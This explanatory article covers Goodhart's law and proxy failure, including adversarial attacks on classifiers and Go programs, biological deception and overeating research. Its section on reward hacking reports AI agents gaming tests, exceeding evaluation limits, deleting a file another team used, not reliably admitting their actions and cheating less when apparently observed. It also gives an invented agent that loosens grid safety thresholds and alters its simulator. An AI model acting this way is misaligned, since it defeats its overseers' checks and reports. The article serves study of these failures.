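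*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because measuring the error would require a formal description of the goal, which the designer lacks. It treats the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest that heavy tails are less likely than this in the reward models they tested, but give no assurance about dependence.

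The outcome also depends on how the proxy scores unfamiliar answers. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the proxy gives every answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer gets an average score if the data contain no information about it. Optimising this proxy reaches a ceiling and does no harm on average. A real reward model may instead give its highest scores to answers unlike any in its data.

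### When the proxy competes with what it leaves out

Overoptimization can also happen because time and resources are limited, even without unfamiliar inputs or random error. In an invented example, a cleaning robot has ten hours a day and starts out idle. It earns 2 points for each hour spent on floors and 1 for each hour on windows, but its owner values an hour on floors at 1 and an hour on windows at 2.

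If training follows the steepest route to a higher reward, it adds two hours of floors for every hour of windows. The reward and the value to the owner both rise until the day is full, with 6⅔ hours of floors and 3⅓ of windows, a reward of 16.7 and a value of 13.3. After that, the reward can rise only by replacing windows with floors, and each hour replaced adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the value. Training ends with ten hours of floors, a reward of 20 and a value of 10.

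Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explained such cases geometrically in *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* (2024). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Described this way, the possible policies form a shape with flat faces, as the robot's possible timetables do. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the best policies for the proxy and the goal begin to differ when optimisation reaches a face on which the two rewards rank policies differently. In the robot example, that face consists of the timetables that use the full ten-hour day.

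#### Features that the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave something out altogether. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth explains their model and disputes their account of when such proxies lead to harm.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as happiness or beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The true utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources.

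Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges on the best possible proxy value, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. Otherwise, someone could reduce an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts, which would raise the proxy value. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Since significance and originality take time and don't add to that number, the department ends up publishing many variations of the same paper.

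This doesn't yet show that the department is worse off, because more papers might make up for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that the available resources allow and that have at least that much utility must be closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lower limits. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exhaust the resources or take utility below that level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every proxy and every level of utility, optimisation can push utility below that level and keep it there when some omitted feature has a low enough minimum.

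Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his main example, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below 0, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each had a utility of 6 and is now worse off, while someone who started with 2 of each had a utility of 4 and is now slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. If y could fall to −10, utility would end near −5.7, but the theorem doesn't establish whether real features can fall that far.

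Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can still fail when there is a limit on how bad things can get. For example, if we rescale x + y to run from 0 to 1 while keeping all states in the same order, compactness no longer holds, but the person who started with 3 of each is still worse off.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

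- *Minimal balance*: in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best outcome.
- *Actual balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are.

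Minimal balance holds from both starting points in the example, but actual balance holds only for the person who started with 3 of each. These conditions fit the cases better, though actual balance nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires that losing the omitted feature be worse than the status quo. In a real case, we would still need to find out whether that is true and whether the feature competes for resources with the ones the proxy counts. The theorem also covers only the end of optimisation, so it can't show how soon the harm begins.

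### Why a less capable optimiser can do better

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers how the agent's ability affects the result. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. A highly capable agent can cause outcomes that random behaviour never would, including very bad ones that score well. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and scores higher for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

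The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the theorem may overstate how much information a designer has to supply.

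A second theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, gives a more hopeful result. It limits the agent by having it maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policy)

where the starting policy is one that does as well as possible without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. At λ = 0 the agent keeps this policy, and as λ grows it optimises the proxy harder. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero that do better on average than the starting policy. The only special requirement is that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. Even a crude proxy can then help to choose between them.

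The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist. It doesn't show how to find them or how large the benefit would be, and a designer who already has a proxy can't assume it is suitable.

### Stopping early and collecting new comparisons

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. In the invented best-of-n curve, a developer who stopped at n = 10 would get 83% of the greatest possible gain, so stopping somewhat too soon loses little of the gain. Gao's curves could help predict the peak for a similar reward model, but fitting them requires some measure of true quality.

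Neth points out that even noticing a decline can be hard. The harm may be delayed or affect something nobody measures, and a fall in true value may have an unrelated cause. For example, a company that optimises for daily use might not see customers leave until months later.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. The new data would bring unfamiliar answers within the range of the reward model's training data, but in this calculation they would not reduce the regressional loss.

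### KL penalties

Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, so a chatbot that moves further from the starting model needs a higher score to offset the larger penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

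KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how far optimisation has gone. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement. A model can change its style a great deal without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change may exploit the reward model.

The KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², so scores above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A model that produces them once in 100 answers raises its average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, up from once in a trillion, its average also rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average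 score while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the extreme scores are errors, nearly all the model's answers are no better than before.

They also prove that when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality indefinitely. Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can create a new one. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

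### Quantilization

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best. A chatbot with a 1% quantilizer would rank its starting model's possible answers by proxy score, then pick one at random from the top 1%. No answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The KL penalty doesn't guarantee any such limit. In the example above, answers with scores over a million became ten million times as likely while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

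The guarantee depends on how rarely the starting model gives harmful answers. If the starting model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, the quantilizer gives it at most once in 10,000 times, but an answer the starting model gives once in 1,000 times could appear once in ten. A quantilizer also loses most of the benefit of excellent answers that the starting model hardly ever writes.

Choosing the fraction is difficult too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed selecting the top 1%, and with some heavy-tailed errors this is already too strict, even for a proxy that has a correlation of 0.99 with quality. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, expected quality returns to the starting model's level as selection becomes ever stricter.

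The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent applies a 1% quantilizer separately to each of ten steps, a harmful ten-step plan can become up to 100^10 times as likely. Ranking whole plans would restore the limit of 100, but the agent would then need a starting model whose complete plans are rarely harmful.

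## How does exploitation by another agent differ from the other two failures?

In an adversarial failure, a second optimiser searches for inputs that satisfy the proxy and also serve its own goal. By contrast, when a developer samples 60,000 answers from a chatbot and keeps the highest-scoring one, a bad answer may win by accident. The second optimiser may be a person, a company, a computer program or natural selection acting on another species. It often doesn't need to push the proxy to an extreme, because an ordinary value is enough to get the response that serves its goal.

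### Anticipating a metric, or being paid by it

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *adversarial misalignment* for cases where an agent with its own goal anticipates the regulator's metric. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates an opponent by rewarding high scores.

In an invented example, a company hires every applicant who scores at least 12 in an interview. The company cares only about ability, but the score is the sum of ability and charm, which are unrelated and each spread evenly from 0 to 10. About 32% of applicants pass, and their average ability is 7.3.

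A college wants the company to hire as many of its graduates as possible. It knows how the interview works, so it sends only graduates with a charm of 9 or more. Their average ability is an unremarkable 5, yet 75% of them pass, and those who pass average 6.2 in ability. The college hasn't falsified anything, and none of its graduates scores higher than an ordinary applicant could. It would have had no reason to select for charm if the company had used a written test.

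Suppose the company pays a recruitment agency for every candidate who passes. The agency may coach its candidates in interview technique, which raises their scores but not their ability. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, in which the agent changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant. The agency may instead screen thousands of people and send only the top scorers. Screening does not change the candidates, but it adds selection pressure to a metric that was already imperfect, so Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect.

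The company can stop the agency's coaching by ending the payments. It can't stop the college that way, and if it changes the interview, the college can change whom it sends.

When a teacher alters grades, it is a causal failure if the teacher is the one using them to track learning, but a cobra effect if a school pays the teacher for high grades.

### Signals that became worth faking

In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs challenged the view that animal signals exist to share information, arguing that animals often signal to manipulate each other. Their 1984 chapter explained how this could begin. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so other dogs benefit from retreating when they see bared teeth. Once they retreat reliably, a dog can win a dispute by baring its teeth with no intention of biting. Bared teeth were worth faking because they were a good proxy for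 an attack and other dogs relied on them.

Some orchids attract pollinators by imitating female insects. In 2003 Florian Schiestl and colleagues found that an Australian orchid attracts male wasps with a single compound, which the females of that wasp species also produce. The males respond to the right chemical from the wrong source, whereas a gull drawn to a giant egg responds to an exaggerated cue. A male that ignored the chemical would also ignore females. Anne Gaskett and colleagues reported in 2008 that males of another Australian wasp often ejaculate on the orchids that deceive them, which wastes sperm.

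Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* exploit a signal that depends on timing. A male *Photinus* firefly flashes in flight, and a female of his species answers after a characteristic delay. A *Photuris* female gives the same answer and eats the male when he arrives. In 1975 James Lloyd reported that females of one *Photuris* species could give suitable answers to males of several prey species. The deception would fail if the delay were unusually long, so the predator has to keep it within the normal range.

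In 1999 Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nick Davies found that reed warbler parents judge how much food to bring from the total area of open mouths and the rate of calling. A cuckoo chick has thrown out the other eggs or chicks, so the parents see one mouth instead of several. It makes up for this by calling as fast as a whole brood, and gets about as much food as four young warblers would. Writers often cite the cuckoo chick as a supernormal stimulus because its mouth is so large and brightly coloured, but the parents do roughly the normal amount of work for a chick that isn't theirs.

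### Why victims stay exploitable

Natural selection doesn't remove a response just because another species exploits it. In an invented example, a male firefly gains 1 unit of fitness by reaching a real female and loses 9 by reaching a predator. If a share q of the answering flashes is false, approaching them pays on average as long as

1 − q > 9q

which means that fewer than one answer in ten is false. Below that level, a male that stopped approaching would leave fewer descendants than one that took the risk.

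Dawkins and Krebs gave two further reasons in a 1979 paper on arms races. A rare enemy puts little selection pressure on the species it exploits, because most members never meet it. The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. A cuckoo chick that fails to fool its hosts dies, but a warbler that raises a cuckoo may breed successfully the next time. Selection therefore acts more strongly on the cuckoo's deception than on the warbler's defence.

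When exploitation is common and harmful enough, defences against it can spread and change which tricks work. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia, for example, sometimes abandon a nest that contains only a cuckoo chick. Naomi Langmore and colleagues (2003) found that the wrens abandoned about 40% of the chicks of one cuckoo species, whose begging calls resemble those of young wrens, and every chick of a second species, which uses fairy-wrens as hosts less often.

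A parasitic finch in Zambia lays its eggs in the nests of a small warbler, the tawny-flanked prinia, which throws out eggs that look wrong. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens (2012) compared eggs collected in one place over 40 years. Both species' eggs had become more varied in colour, and the finch's eggs matched prinia eggs of the same period better than those of other periods. This evidence is correlational, but it fits an arms race in which each side keeps responding to the other.

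Solar panels, by contrast, would not change to attract an insect that had learned to avoid them.

### A program that learned to steer people

In these natural cases, each trick took many generations to evolve. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for tricks that work on people. They recorded how people performed a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer that network. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

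In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither was better overall. It tried to make people prefer one of the squares, and they chose that square 70% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player was likely to keep choosing that square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player probably wouldn't see them. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. People were using recent rewards as a proxy for which square was more rewarding, which is sensible when rewards don't depend on what the player is about to do. Every reward was the usual size, and both squares had the same total,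 so no feature of the input was extreme.

The adversary clearly steered people's choices but may not have cost them any money. Someone who chose at random would collect 25 rewards on average, and so would someone who collected all the target's rewards and none of the others.

The trust game shows a conflict of interest more clearly. A volunteer received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any amount to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, also repaid generously early on to encourage investment, but then shared the proceeds. The first version earned significantly more than the second,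 which left a smaller gap between the players' earnings. The same method can therefore serve or exploit a person, depending on the goal its designer gives it.

The remaining task showed a smaller effect. In 350 trials, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and could not see how anyone responded. People made an average of 11.7 errors against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

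An exploit that worked on one kind of victim largely failed on another. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversary for people in the squares task against a simple learning algorithm, which chose the target only 55% of the time. The adversary trained on the algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target 58% of the time. Against the victims they had trained on, the two adversaries achieved 76% and 74%. Similarly, an orchid that smells like the female of one wasp species may attract no other species.

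A later paper, *Attractor Inversion* (2026), models the first and third tasks and argues that the adversary steers people by changing the pattern their choices settle into, rather than by manipulating one choice at a time. That pattern includes what people tend to do when no reward comes.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image-recognition networks misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. As *Adversarial attacks in deep learning* explains, an attacker may want the network to give any wrong answer or a particular one. Some attacks spread tiny changes over the whole image, while others add a conspicuous patch.

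A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 0.01, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.03. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which raises the total by 10. Testing the classifier on pictures with random noise would reveal almost nothing about this weakness.

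Adversarial examples may also exploit real regularities. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, although people still saw the original objects. They labelled the altered pictures with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the patterns that people couldn't see must have been useful for identifying objects in ordinary pictures. The attacker had supplied a cue that normally indicates an object without the object itself, much as the orchid produces a wasp's scent without the wasp.

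### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a more capable system is harder to fool. It used KataGo, a program stronger than the one that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go programs usually improve by playing against copies of themselves. The researchers instead trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play Go well. The adversary could see which moves KataGo would choose but not the program's inner workings, and it could make only legal moves.

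The adversary first learned to lure KataGo into ending the game too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary the win. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because human players would have scored the board as a win for KataGo. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from making this mistake and kept training the adversary, which then found a more serious flaw.

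KataGo misjudged large groups of stones connected in a ring, treating them as nearly impossible to capture. The adversary encouraged it to build such a group, then slowly surrounded and captured it. This worked in 96% of games when KataGo simulated 4,096 moves before each turn, a superhuman setting, and in 72% when it simulated 10 million. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned the strategy and repeatedly beat KataGo without a computer's help.

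This case combines exploitation with a distribution shift. Large rings are unusual in ordinary games, so KataGo had probably rarely had to judge them correctly. But the board had not changed. The adversary created the unfamiliar position because KataGo handled it badly.

*Beyond the Board*, a follow-up from the same organisation, FAR.AI, describes three attempts at defence. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training, which stopped the original adversary. A newly trained adversary still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulated moves, and 27% at 65,536. The team also found an unrelated weakness: KataGo gave away two stones for no apparent reason.

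In the second defence, which *Beyond the Board* compares to the arms race in cybersecurity, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, but a new attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 simulated moves. For the third defence, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, but a retrained version of the ring attack beat that too.

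The defences did make attacks harder to find. These results concern programs from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how easily someone could beat a more recent one.

### When people adapt to a known rule

An agent can exploit a proxy without being hostile or even breaking a rule. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better result from a classifier whose rule they know. If a school used the number of books in a child's home to predict success, parents who wanted a place could buy books.

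Their model is a game with two moves. The designer announces a classifier f. A person with features x may then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to make

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible, where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. This closely resembles adversarial misalignment, because the person acts after seeing the metric and before the designer selects.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 50, a cut-off that indicates who will repay. People can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, at a cost of 0.1 per point, and a loan is worth 1 to them. Anyone who starts at 40 or above will therefore pay to reach 50. If the bank foresees this, it can move the cut-off to 60, and then only people who started at 50 or above will find it worthwhile to reach it.

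The bank has restored its accuracy, but someone with an honest score of 55 must now spend 0.5 to get a loan that used to require no effort. The method also depends on knowing how hard it is for people to change their scores. If some can do so more easily than others, a single higher cut-off will exclude honest applicants and still admit some who are good at gaming the score.

Sometimes people respond to a rule by improving what it was meant to measure. A borrower who raises their credit score by paying off debts may have become a safer customer. Someone who knows only that scores rose after a bank published its rule can't tell whether borrowers became safer or gamed the rule.

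### Is a model that games its own grader an adversary?

Like a cuckoo, a language model that passes a coding test without solving the problem satisfies a check without providing what the check was for. But cuckoos and warblers are separate species under separate selection pressures, whereas a developer sets up both a model's training and its grader. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such a model counts as a second agent.

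On one view, reward hacking results from optimisation pressure alone. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes it as models converging during training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This can happen even if the model has no goal of its own.

Others think that a model that repeatedly succeeds at gaming its evaluator can become more like an opponent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a model trained on shortcuts can learn to represent the evaluator as separate from the task, and may then look for weaknesses in new evaluators.

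Intent to deceive can't be the test of whether a model is an adversary, because orchids have no intentions and still count as adversaries. They count because selection among orchids favours fooling wasps, and continues to do so if the wasps change. A trained model would be comparable if it looked for new ways to pass when the usual one failed, while nobody was training it. Even then, it would have more in common with the cobra breeder than the cuckoo, since the developer's own reward created the incentive to score well.

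Some models search on their own for ways past a check, so the developer's search during training does not fully explain their behavior. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which coding agents with an impossible task often cheated on the tests even when their instructions forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that tried other routes after developers blocked the one they had been using.

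An agent that breaks a rule in pursuit of a goal may have misunderstood the rule, though. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, on tests in which models had to find hidden text by hacking a simulated system within set limits. All five models sometimes went beyond the limits. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. Models that admitted the actions often described them as permitted, possibly because they had misread the rules. But the models did not reliably admit the actions when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention them.

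AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Figures from December 2026 also vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. This table combines its figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

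| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between models mean little. The measure also covers more than gaming a grader because, as Faisal explains, it includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which may have been carelessness rather than exploitation. The figures show that cheating is far from inevitable, but we can't use them to tell an adversary from a badly trained assistant.

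Comparisons between related models give the optimisation view some support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without that training, cheated much less on the same tasks.

A model that has learned to cheat on some tasks can start cheating on others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on examples of minor cheating led to a large increase in successful cheating where the harm was serious. The model may have learned a general strategy of satisfying graders or a general habit of cutting corners, and either would produce much the same result.

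Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Agents copied less when the cheat was labelled as rejected, but most still copied it. An agent that cared only about passing should avoid a method that had just failed, so the agents seem to have been partly imitating their teammates and partly pursuing acceptance.

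*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small test from November 2026 of whether a model's cheating depends on whether it appears to be observed. The experimenter added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. A fixed habit should not respond to such a line, so the newer model's behaviour looks more strategic. But the line may also have made clear that the experimenter wanted an honest attempt, in which case the model was following its instructions better. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment.

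## Which failure explains overeating of sweet and processed food?

Food companies profit when people eat more, so overeating may be another case of exploitation. But people also overeat cakes they baked themselves, and most people in rich countries have more food within reach than foragers did. Food is one of the few examples where controlled experiments can help separate the three failures.

### Would an ancestor have benefited from a Twinkie?

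In the comments on *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a reader named Elizabeth objected to sugar as an example of extremal failure. She argued that sugar was never a proxy for vitamins, because it was rarer than they were. A taste for sugar helped people get calories, and an ancestor who found a Twinkie, a cream-filled snack cake, would have been better off eating it. In her view the signal was accurate, but people evolved to want sugar without limit even though too much of it is harmful.

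Garrabrant replied that this was exactly why the example worked. He said people had in effect learned that sugar is good when it was scarce, then became so skilled at getting it that they reached amounts at which the lesson no longer held. He agreed that this was not an adversarial failure. Elizabeth preferred to keep "Goodhart" for cases where the signal or the value stays in its old range but the signal no longer tracks the value, as when an artificial sweetener provides sweetness without calories.

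Part of the disagreement was about the goal. Elizabeth treated sweetness as a proxy for calories, and Garrabrant treated sugar as a proxy for what is good for the eater. A gram of sugar contains about 4 calories (kcal) however much someone has already eaten, so sweetness still works as a proxy for calories in a Twinkie, but it fails as a proxy for health once the eater has had enough.

Artificial sweeteners produce the signal without the value under either reading. A diet cola tastes about as sweet as an ordinary one, so the signal isn't extreme, but the drink has almost no calories. If the goal is energy, the closest label is causal Goodhart, because the manufacturer has raised the sweetness directly without adding the energy it used to indicate. A seller who passed the drink off as nourishing would make the failure adversarial, but most buyers choose it because it lacks calories. As with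 contraception, they want the pleasure without its usual result. It is uncertain whether sweeteners help them. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight because it found no long-term benefit for body fat.

### Is the problem that food is always available?

If the cause is a changed environment, the most important changes are probably that food is constantly available and daily life is less strenuous. The Hadza of Tanzania, some of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, offer a rough comparison. Honey is their favourite food and supplies around 15% of their calories. It is about four-fifths sugar, a higher proportion than in most chocolate bars, yet obesity is rare among the Hadza. Intense sweetness is therefore not new. But a Hadza forager has to find a nest, often climb to it and drive off the bees, so honey is not constantly available.

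Low activity may contribute less to weight gain than people assume. In 2012 Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured how much energy 30 Hadza adults used. The Hadza were far more active than Americans and Europeans, but after allowing for body size they used about as much energy each day. One foraging group today can't represent every ancestral diet. Still, if a more active life adds so little to daily energy use, people in rich countries are probably gaining weight mainly because they eat more.

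Americans' consumption of added sugar peaked around 1999 and then fell, while the share of adults with obesity rose from about 31% to 42% by 2018, so a rise in obesity does not necessarily mean that people are eating more sugar. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (Cato Unbound, 2017), a reply to the writer Gary Taubes, rejects his claims that sugar is the main cause of obesity and that calorie intake and physical activity are unimportant.

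### Twenty people on a hospital ward

The best-known experiment tested ultra-processed food, the NOVA category for industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each person ate ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium, offered participants about twice as much food as they needed, and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

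People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. The extra calories came about equally from carbohydrate and fat. People ate about the same amount of sugar on both diets (93 and 97 grams a day), so the additional carbohydrate must have been mostly starch.

This result is evidence that abundance alone doesn't explain overeating. Food was free and plentiful on both diets, and physical activity hardly differed, yet people lost weight on the unprocessed diet.

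The trial gives only limited support to the idea that people overeat these foods because they taste better, since participants rated both sets of meals as about equally pleasant. However, they gave these ratings after the first bite, so the ratings may not reflect how much they wanted to keep eating later in the meal.

Hall and colleagues did not design the trial to find out why people ate more, and the menus differed in several ways. The researchers matched the fibre by dissolving supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals, and these drinks also lowered the meals' average calories per gram. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed food. People also ate it faster, and it had slightly less protein. If people kept eating until they had enough protein, the protein gap could account for at most half of the difference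 in calories eaten.

The trial was also short, with no break between the diets. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, so the gap might have narrowed further in a longer trial, though it was still 459 kcal a day in the final week. Participants did not choose or pay for their food. The ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones, a difference that would matter to many families.

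### More calories in less food

*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the trial's records of what people left on their plates. Not counting drinks and snacks, all 20 participants ate more food by weight on the unprocessed diet. On average, they ate 57% more but took in 330 fewer kcal a day. Just over half the weight they ate on that diet was food with less than 1 kcal per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables.

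The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 kcal, while the average ultra-processed meal weighed 424 grams and contained 830 kcal. To get only 719 kcal from the ultra-processed food, people would have had to stop at about 367 grams. They made around four-fifths of that reduction, so their appetite adjusted to the richer food, but too little to keep their calorie intake the same. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, an earlier reanalysis of the same meals, also concludes that people respond to the calories in energy-rich food.

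Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people on the unprocessed diet were giving up some calories to get vitamins and minerals. If so, an evolved preference was working well on ordinary food. But they proposed this explanation after the trial, and participants ate 99% of the blueberries but only 25% of the side salad, so they were not seeking out every vegetable.

They also looked at how evenly each food's energy was split between carbohydrate and fat. Their index is

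1 − |2x − 1|

where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. A food with 300 kcal from carbohydrate and 100 from fat has x = 0.75 and scores 0.5. An even split scores 1, and pure fat or pure carbohydrate scores 0. Earlier experiments had found that people value foods with an even split, such as croissants, more than equally calorific cheese or pretzels. At lunch, the ultra-processed foods that people ate averaged 0.65 on this index and the unprocessed ones 0.43.

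The Brazilian *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* says that natural unprocessed foods don't combine high sugar with high fat. Milk contains modest amounts of both, so sugar and fat do occur together in nature, but rarely. Foods high in both are more likely to fall outside the range our ancestors ate than foods that are merely sweet, since honey is full of sugar.

### Separating richness from taste

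Hall's team then ran a second trial with four week-long diets. The trial used an ingredient-based definition of "hyper-palatable" food from the psychologist Tera Fazzino and colleagues. A food qualifies, for example, if fat and sugar each supply more than 20% of its calories. Some combinations of salt with fat or carbohydrate also qualify. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) gave interim results for 18 of the 36 people then planned.

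| Diet | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Extra intake (kcal/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, rich and hyper-palatable | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 |
| Ultra-processed, rich | 1.90 | 56% | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, neither | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 |

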